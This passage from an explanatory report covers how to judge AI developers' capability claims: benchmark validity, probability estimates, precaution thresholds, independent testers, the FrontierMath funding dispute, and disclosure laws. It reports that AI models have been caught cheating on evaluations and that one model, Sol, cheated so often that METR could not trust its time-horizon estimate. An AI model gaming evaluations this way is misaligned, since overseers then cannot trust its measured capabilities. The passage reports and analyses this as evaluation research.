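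*Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), a guide for policymakers from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), offers a way to test that inference. The evaluator first decides whether the claim is about a criterion, which a test can measure directly (such as accuracy at arithmetic), or a construct, which is an abstract quality (such as intelligence). The evaluator then states the claim and, finally, asks whether the evidence supports it.

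Their main example is GPQA, a set of 448 questions on which experts with doctorates score only 65%. They consider three claims that someone might base on a high score.

| Claim | Verdict | What would strengthen it |
|---|---|---|
| The model can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry | Mostly supported | Guidance on how to interpret the score |
| It can answer specialised graduate-level questions across the sciences | Needs more evidence | Other fields, such as medicine and engineering, and open-ended questions |
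| It has general reasoning ability | Largely unsupported | More kinds of reasoning, comparison with other reasoning tests, and tasks outside science |

All three claims rest on the same accurate number, but a claim needs more evidence the further it goes beyond what the test measured. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025), the paper behind the guide, quotes the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl: "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences."

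This applies to sceptics as well. *Measurement to Meaning* objects to dismissing a benchmark because it fails to measure something grand. A high score on Mathematical Olympiad problems is poor evidence of human-level reasoning but reasonable evidence that the model can do textbook linear algebra.

For the third step, Salaudeen and colleagues list five kinds of validity, each with a question. They work equally well on the hacking example.

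| Kind of validity | Question | Applied to a lead on a hacking index |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Does the test cover all the relevant cases? | Epoch AI's index mostly measures building exploits, so it says little about finding flaws |
| Criterion | Do the results agree with an established standard? | Do models that score higher also do better in the hands of professional security testers? |
| Construct | Does the test measure the intended ability? | A model that cheats, as AISI has caught models doing, can score well without the skill |
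| External | Would the result hold in other settings? | Many of the test networks had nobody defending them |
| Consequential | What happens when people act on the result? | Officials may treat a lead on the index as proof of danger, or a low score as proof of safety |

The guide's verdicts are subjective, as its creators acknowledge, and are given in words instead of numbers. An evaluator can still use them by giving the inference its own probability. Suppose the evaluator is 76% sure that the model leads the index by six months and thinks there is a 50% chance that such a lead would carry over to well-defended networks. Multiplying the two gives 38% for the wider claim. The true figure may be a little higher, since the model could be unusually good against defended networks without leading the index.

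A high benchmark score does not always mean that a model can do a job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch AI's standard for employees, including the two that lead the ECI. The finding is more credible because Epoch AI publishes that index and would have gained from showing that a high score means a model can do the job. The finding does not invalidate the two models' scores or the claim that they are the best on those benchmarks.

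### Belief and precaution

An estimate of 28% means the claim is probably false. It doesn't follow that an official should do nothing about it.

Suppose that ignoring a real danger does ten times as much harm as taking precautions against a false one. Out of 100 cases with a 9% chance of danger, nine would be real, and ignoring them would do 90 units of harm. Taking precautions in every case would do 91 units of harm, one for each false danger. The totals are about equal, so precautions are worth taking when the chance of danger is above one in eleven (about 9%). At 28% they are clearly justified, and the official doesn't need to wait for the test.

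The 20% starting estimate was already above 9%, so the announcement did not change what the official should have been doing, though it raised the official's confidence. Only silence or a negative test would have made it reasonable to relax, by lowering the estimate to 3% or 8% respectively. This is common when the possible harm is large, so arguments about whether a company is exaggerating can take up time without affecting the decision.

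A six-month lead is not necessarily dangerous. If only half of such leads would be, the 28% estimate falls to 14%, which is still above the threshold. The 20% starting estimate falls to 10%, which is only just above it.

The ten-to-one ratio also depends on the precaution. Asking for early access to the model, or telling hospitals to install security updates sooner, does little harm if the danger isn't real. Blocking a release does much more. If ignoring the danger were only twice as bad as blocking a harmless model, the threshold would be 33%, and the official would be right to wait for the test. For a hospital deciding whether to buy the model, acting on a false claim may be the worse mistake. If buying a tool that doesn't work is three times as bad as missing one that does, the hospital should buy only if the probability that the tool works is above 75%.

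The estimate and the decision should therefore appear separately. If an evaluator reports 76% because the danger is serious, when the evidence supports 28%, the number is useless to the hospital. Inflating the estimate also weakens the warning, because officials who learn about it will start to discount the evaluator's numbers.

### How sceptics go wrong

Sceptics can get this arithmetic wrong as easily as enthusiasts can, for example by discounting twice. An evaluator may cut the starting estimate from 20% to 10% because the company is known to exaggerate, and then use the 60% as well. The estimate is then 15% instead of 28% after the announcement, and 58% instead of 76% after the positive test. The company's habit of exaggerating should affect only the 60%, because it has no bearing on how often models have beaten the trend or on the accuracy of a test that the company didn't run.

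Another mistake is to dismiss a claim because its maker profits from it. A profit motive makes the source more likely to make the claim when it is false. But even if a company always announced a leap when it had none, and did so 95% of the time when it had one, its announcement would lower the estimate only from 20% to 19%. To lower it to 5%, a listener would have to believe that the company was nearly five times as likely to announce a leap without one as with one. That can happen, as in the earlier example of a company that gains by withholding a weak model, but it needs a separate argument. A profit motive alone is a reason to ignore the claim and return to the starting estimate, not to go below it.

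Sceptics may also ask for more evidence from one side than the other. A correspondent whom Marcus quoted on Mythos complained, fairly, that the conditions of Anthropic's tests and the part people had played in them weren't clear. The correspondent then gave a "gut" feeling that a public release would bring some advances, but far short of what Anthropic seemed to imply. The unclear conditions were a good reason to stay near the starting estimate, but they didn't support the correspondent's forecast any more than Anthropic's.

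Negative results often escape scrutiny in the same way. In the worked example, a negative result lowers 28% to 8% because the test catches 80% of real leaps. If the testers had used an old checkpoint or tasks that were too easy, the test might catch only 30%, and the same result would lower 28% only to 24%. Before seeing a result, it helps to ask whether one would accept the test whichever way it came out.

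### The inputs are guesses

The 20%, the 95% and the 60% are all guesses, so the result should not be reported as "76.0%", which makes it look more scientific than it is. But a reader who discounts an announcement without doing the arithmetic is also guessing at a likelihood ratio, and nobody can correct that guess because it isn't written down.

The evaluator should vary the guesses and check whether the conclusion changes. Suppose the starting estimate could be anywhere from 5% to 30%, the developer's rate of exaggeration from 30% to 80%, and the test's false-alarm rate from 5% to 38%. The estimate after a positive test then ranges from 12%, with every input at its least favourable to the claim, to 96%, with every input at its most favourable. That range is so wide that it is nearly useless as a statement of belief, but all of it lies above the 9% threshold, so the case for cheap precautions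 doesn't depend on the guesses. Before the test, the range is 6% to 58%, which includes values below the threshold, so the guesses do matter, and an official who disagrees with the evaluator can see which one to dispute.

When Epoch AI assessed Mythos, one of the benchmarks it used, ExploitGym, included flaws that no attacker could turn into the required kind of exploit. The benchmark's makers could give only a rough estimate that 60% to 70% of the tasks were possible. Epoch AI assumed a ceiling of 65% and then checked other values. Its results were not sensitive to the choice as long as the ceiling was at least 50%, so the guess did not need refining.

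Estimates also improve if evaluators check them against what happened. An evaluator who gives 28% to each of twenty announcements should later find that five or six were real leaps. If twelve were, either the 60% was too high or the 20% was too low, and the evaluator should revise them before making the next twenty estimates.

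## What rules and institutions make claims more reliable?

To estimate a capability from a developer's claim, an evaluator has to guess how often the developer claims advances it hasn't made and how much outside tests depend on the developer's help. Rules and institutions can reduce both. Outside testing makes a false claim more likely to be exposed, and penalties give developers a reason not to make one. A duty to disclose makes it harder to publish only the good results. But each remedy can also give a company a new reason to distort what it says, sometimes by understating its capabilities.

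### Who lets the testers in

AISI, METR and Epoch AI have produced much of the independent evidence about frontier models, on quite different terms.

| Body | Who pays | What it sees | A known limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | The British government | Some models before release | Had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| METR | Donors and some government money | Some unreleased models, including their private reasoning | OpenAI could legally block some of its conclusions |
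| Epoch AI | Grants and commissioned work | Mostly models on public sale | OpenAI owns many of the problems in its best-known test |

METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol combined good access with weak independence. OpenAI gave METR the model's raw reasoning and a guide to setting up the harness. In return, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post. METR reports that it changed no conclusions because of the review, and that both sides informally understood it as a check for confidential material. Still, OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the exercise as "robust formal oversight".

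METR's test of Sol also failed to produce an estimate that METR trusted. The test measures a model's time horizon, the length of task (in hours of skilled human work) at which the model succeeds half the time. Sol cheated so often that the estimate depended on how METR treated cheating: about 11 hours if it counted as failure, 71 hours if METR excluded those attempts, and over 270 hours if it counted as success. METR concluded that Sol was not far beyond the state of the art, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. A reader who treated that conclusion as fully independent of OpenAI's claims would count some of OpenAI's evidence twice.

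METR got better terms for a report on the risk that AI agents act against the companies that run them. According to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could decide which of their non-public evidence appeared but had no editorial control. METR says in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that it sent the companies a draft a week before publication to notify them, not to get their approval. It had also offered them a "silent exit", apparently a way to withdraw without a public announcement. That option weakens the evidence, because readers can't tell a company that left from one that never joined. METR acknowledges that it chose this design partly because it needs good relations with the companies.

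METR depends on AI companies more for access to their models than for money. It takes no funding from them and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, though it uses "significant free tokens" that the companies provide. In August 2026 METR announced about $71 million in new commitments over six months. However, a developer it criticised could still refuse to give it access to the next model.

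Other arrangements give the developer even more control. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites studies of early audits in which the developer chose and paid the "external" assessor, set the scope, and could sometimes veto bad results. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored OpenAI's safety policy 25% on third-party replication because OpenAI promised outside testing only if it thought a deployment warranted it, and then only "when available and feasible".

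How much access testers have to a model affects how much weight a negative result deserves. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes black-box access, in which testers can only send prompts and read the outputs, from white-box access, in which they can also inspect the model's internal workings and train it further. More access and more time reduce the risk of missing a dangerous ability, and they can also prevent false alarms, since testers can rerun a surprising result. Developers worry that granting access will leak secrets and take up staff time. Charnock and colleagues think that safeguards common in other industries, such as temporary accounts and supervised document rooms, can address most of these concerns.

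"An outside body found no dangerous capability" could describe four days of prompting or a month of close inspection, so a report should give the test's terms, such as its length and method, alongside its score.

### FrontierMath and o3

The best-known dispute over an evaluator's independence involved Epoch AI. In November 2024 it announced FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems so hard that the leading models solved less than 2% of them. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved over 25%. Epoch AI disclosed around the same time that OpenAI had funded the benchmark.

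Epoch AI did not at first disclose what OpenAI had received for funding FrontierMath. *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had the questions and solutions, except for the solutions to a set of 50 problems, which Epoch AI would withhold. Epoch AI could test any company's model and publish the result, but it needed OpenAI's permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement. It had asked for that permission before the November announcement and received it only shortly before the o3 launch.

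Many of the mathematicians who wrote the FrontierMath problems did not know that OpenAI was funding the work. *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, the forum post that set off the dispute, says they signed non-disclosure agreements and avoided using email or shared documents to keep the problems from AI companies. The contract allowed Epoch AI to tell them that an AI company was sponsoring the work, and Epoch AI accepts that it should have done so more systematically.

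Meyer (2025), in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*, quotes an apology from Epoch AI's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, who wrote that OpenAI had made "a verbal agreement" not to train on the problems and that the held-back set "enables us to independently verify model capabilities". That set was still unfinished, and Epoch AI's lead mathematician said at the time that he believed OpenAI's score but couldn't vouch for it until Epoch AI had run its own test. Gary Marcus, whom the title quotes, wanted OpenAI to say whether it had trained on the material, directly or indirectly.

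On April 18, 2025, Epoch AI reported that the public version of o3 scored about 10%. There are innocent explanations for the gap between this score and OpenAI's own result. Crouse (2025) notes in *OpenAI's o3* that OpenAI had tested a pre-release version in December and that the set of problems had changed since. According to Dataconomy, ARC Prize said the public model was "tuned for chat/product use" and ran with less computing power, and an OpenAI employee said the company had optimised it for speed and everyday use.

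A smaller model, o3-mini, showed the same pattern. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* gives OpenAI's figure, obtained with a programming tool, as 32% and Epoch AI's as 11%. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used a stronger harness, more computing power or a different selection of problems, but said it lacked "full insight into their methods".

The drop from 25% to 10% is, if anything, slight evidence against the worst suspicion, that o3 had memorised the solutions. Repeating memorised solutions takes little computing power, so the released o3 should have kept more of its score unless OpenAI had retrained it heavily. More probably, both scores were correct but came from different checkpoints and settings. Still, anyone who bought o3 because of the 25% got a model that scored 10%, and for four months nobody outside OpenAI could point this out.

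*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites this episode in calling for clearer disclosure of funding, and adds that third-party tests often produce "substantially lower scores" than developers report. However, Epoch AI's reruns of the science test GPQA came out close to the published scores. Gaps seem to appear on tests where the harness and the computing budget matter most.

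FrontierMath remains in use after the scandal, though its answer key needed correcting. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that a June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. It also states that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), every model's score rose and the rankings stayed similar, so the old key had understated every model's performance. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 ranked first, with 87% on the main set and 88% on the hardest tier, so any advantage OpenAI gained by owning the problems was not enough to keep a rival from leading.

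### When scores carry legal weight

Epoch AI had approached several other possible funders before it took OpenAI's money. Economists would expect it to have trouble finding funders. In *The Benchmark Ceiling*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) point out that a good benchmark helps regulators, customers and researchers who never paid for it, so its builder recovers only part of its value and will spend too little on it. The shortage gets worse as models improve, because only very hard questions still separate the best models, and few experts can write them.

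In one theoretical model of how companies influence tests, a company can spend effort to raise the weight of the questions that favour it. It gains more from this when more depends on the score and when the test's designers are easier to influence. Suppose AI model A scores 90% on coding and 60% on biology, and AI model B scores the reverse. With equal weights, both get 75%. If A's developer persuades the designers to give coding 70% of the weight, A gets 81% and B gets 69%, though neither AI model has changed. Leaving out some biology questions would have the same effect but be harder to notice.

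This result follows almost directly from the assumptions, so the model doesn't show how common such influence is. It does show that influence is a greater concern when more depends on the score. Control of the test is worth some publicity when scores are used only in press releases, but could be worth billions once a score decides whether a company may sell its product. Esposito and Zhang consider companies that want high scores, but companies can also want low ones. If a high score on a hacking test brings extra duties, for example, a developer gains from a test its model will fail.

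The paper proposes keeping the questions in current use secret but publishing how the test works, including who governs it, who wrote it and how its makers check for leaks. Public money would pay for keeping the test up to date. In 2024, FrontierMath kept its questions from the public but also hid its sponsor, and the company it was about to test had the answers. Evaluators should note, though, that the paper's evidence that expert question-writers are scarce comes from micro1, a company that supplies them.

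### Penalties for false claims

In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what American companies tell investors, brought its first cases over "AI washing", or exaggerating the role of AI in a product. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, announced five cases that September under the name Operation AI Comply, and criminal prosecutors followed with charges of their own.

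| Company | Claim | What the authorities alleged | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia (SEC, 2024) | Its AI used clients' data to guide investments | It did not use the data that way | $225,000 penalty |
| Global Predictions (SEC, 2024) | It was the "first regulated AI financial advisor" | It could not back this up | $175,000 penalty |
| DoNotPay (FTC, 2024) | It offered "the world's first robot lawyer" | It never tested the product against a human lawyer's work | $193,000 payment |
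| Workado (FTC, 2025) | Its tool detected AI-written text with 98% accuracy | The tool was 53% accurate on general text | Order to stop unsupported claims |
| Nate (prosecutors and SEC, 2025) | Its shopping app completed purchases with AI | Workers in the Philippines and elsewhere completed them | Fraud charges against the founder |

Enforcement continued after the change of administration in January 2025, with the Workado and Nate cases. In December 2025 the FTC canceled its order against Rytr, another of the Operation AI Comply companies, partly because, it said, the order burdened innovation. But the agency had accused Rytr of selling a tool that could write fake reviews, not of exaggerating what the tool could do, so the reversal is weak evidence of how it will treat false capability claims.

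Most of these companies had described something that did not exist or that they had never tested. Such cases are relatively easy to prove because investigators can compare the claim with the company's own records. For example, if Nate's founder told investors that AI was doing the work, payroll records showing that people were doing it would contradict that claim.

Investigators have much less to act on when a claim is true but selective. OpenAI's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 was accurate, and a footnote gave Astra's settings. American law prohibits misleading half-truths as well as lies, but in *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024) the Supreme Court held that one of the main rules against securities fraud does not cover pure omissions. A developer that publishes only its best scores may therefore be safe, unless leaving out the others makes its statements misleading. Courts also tend to excuse vague boasts such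 as "the world's most intelligent model" because no reasonable buyer would rely on them. This gives companies a reason to prefer vague claims, although evaluators need specific ones.

Workado's claim came closest to selective truth. According to the FTC, the company built its detector for academic writing and then advertised it for all kinds, much as a developer might quote a score without the conditions that produced it. The FTC could act because the advertisement contained a number that anyone with the tool could test. The big developers' published numbers usually pass such a test, and these developers tend to exaggerate through the inferences they encourage.

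The fines are also small compared with the possible rewards. In April 2026, Allbirds, a struggling shoe company, announced a move into AI, and its market value rose from $21 million to $148 million in a day. The announcement may have been sincere, but a company tempted to invent an AI business could weigh a possible gain of that size against a fine of a few hundred thousand dollars that it might never have to pay. The prospect of prison probably deters founders more than such fines do.

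### Duties to disclose

California's SB 53 covers some claims that fraud law does not. The governor signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). It bars developers of the largest models from making a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Catastrophic risk is, roughly, the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a weapon of mass destruction, a crime or cyberattack the model carries out without meaningful supervision, or a loss of control.

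A company could break the ban by exaggerating a danger as well as by hiding one. But the ban covers only a small part of what companies claim. It might apply to a safety report that hid a model's skill with pathogens, though not to Meta's special leaderboard version of Llama 4.

Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were also reasonable under the circumstances. A developer that tested its model poorly and believed the low score could try to use this exemption. The reasonableness requirement helps the state, because a developer will find weak testing harder to defend after outsiders have published better methods.

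SB 53 also requires large developers to publish, with each new frontier model, a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A company that used no outside evaluators must say so. Without this requirement, the ban on false statements might mainly have led companies to say nothing.

Other parts of the law are weaker than its sponsors first proposed. According to the California Legislature's analysis of late amendments, lawmakers dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Law Commentary's *California Enacts AI Safety Disclosure Law Targeting “Frontier” Model Developers* confirms the limit of $1 million per violation, which the state's attorney general enforces. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic was bringing in revenue at a rate of $30 billion a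 year, or $1 million about every 18 minutes. A finding that a company had lied about catastrophic risk would hurt it far more by damaging its reputation, and that may be the law's main deterrent.

The European Union relies more on outside evaluators. Its AI Act has imposed duties on general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission was due to gain the power to fine their developers in August 2026. A voluntary code of practice gives developers one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. For the riskiest models, the code calls for independent outside evaluation under certain conditions, with "appropriate" access for the evaluators.

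Nobody has yet defined "appropriate". Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access. Black-box access with minimal information might be enough for a minor update, partial access to a model's internals for a large jump in capability, and full access when a decision to release depends on the result. Until regulators adopt a similar standard, a developer could offer a few days of prompting and call it appropriate.

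Neither SB 53 nor the European code clearly entitles outsiders to see the discarded runs and unflattering variants that companies leave out of launch posts. An evaluation team working inside a company could see them, and Anthropic has said it would admit such a team.

### Thresholds that reward low estimates

Companies have a commercial incentive to say their models are powerful, but when a rule attaches duties to dangerous capabilities, they also have an incentive to find that a model falls just short of triggering them. This second incentive is strongest when the company both sets the threshold and judges whether the model reaches it. When OpenAI released o3 in 2025, its own advisory group decided that the model fell short of "High" capability in all three areas that OpenAI had chosen to track. SB 53 does not change this arrangement, since it requires large developers to define and assess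 their own thresholds.

Requiring companies to disclose the risks they discover gives them a reason not to look for any, according to a preliminary METR note reported by PulseAugur, a site that summarises AI news. METR suggested letting companies share some findings only with governments, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries, which would weaken that incentive.

Lawmakers can reduce companies' temptation to test their models badly by first basing rules on measures that poor testing can't lower, such as computing power and revenue. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heavier duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Computing power is a crude guide to danger, but lawmakers can use it to decide who must be tested, and independent testers can then decide which models need more safeguards.

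What a developer stands to lose by reporting a dangerous capability also matters. OpenAI could admit that GPT-6 Astra might be at its "Critical" level for hacking and still sell the model. If a "Critical" finding had meant a ban, OpenAI would have had a strong reason to doubt its own results. A law that required official approval before release would create the same incentive, so it would need evaluators who do their own elicitation and don't rely on the developer's scores.

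### One claim for two audiences

Investors reward high capability estimates and regulators may penalise them, so each pressure could in principle check the other. Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons showed in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (1989) that a speaker may be believable when addressing two audiences together, even if neither could believe the speaker in private.

Requiring a company to tell investors and regulators the same thing can make its claims more reliable. Suppose a company says its model has passed some threshold. Investors' enthusiasm is worth $5 billion to the company if the claim is true, but only $2 billion if it is false, because the enthusiasm fades when the product disappoints. Regulators who believe the claim impose duties that cost the company $3 billion either way. If the company could tell each audience something different, it would claim to investors that the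 model had passed and deny it to regulators, whether or not it had. If it must tell both the same thing, claiming to have passed earns a company $2 billion if its model has passed and loses it $1 billion if not, so it does best by telling the truth in either case.

The check fails if either pressure is much stronger than the other. If the duties cost $1 billion, both companies would claim to have passed the threshold, and if they cost $6 billion, both would deny it. The check also fails if the audiences hear different things. Under SB 53, companies send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, but these are confidential and exempt from public-records requests, so investors can't compare them with what they were told. Some of that secrecy is justified, because a summary might help an attacker or a competitor. Officials who receive the summaries can still compare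 them with what companies say on earnings calls.

Companies can also avoid contradicting themselves by choosing different terms for each audience. Google DeepMind's two statements about self-improvement can both be true, so comparing them doesn't prove that the company misled anyone. The comparison does suggest that a regulator should ask DeepMind how much slower its progress would have been without AI's help. If DeepMind had to answer publicly with a number, the same answer would have to satisfy both investors and regulators.
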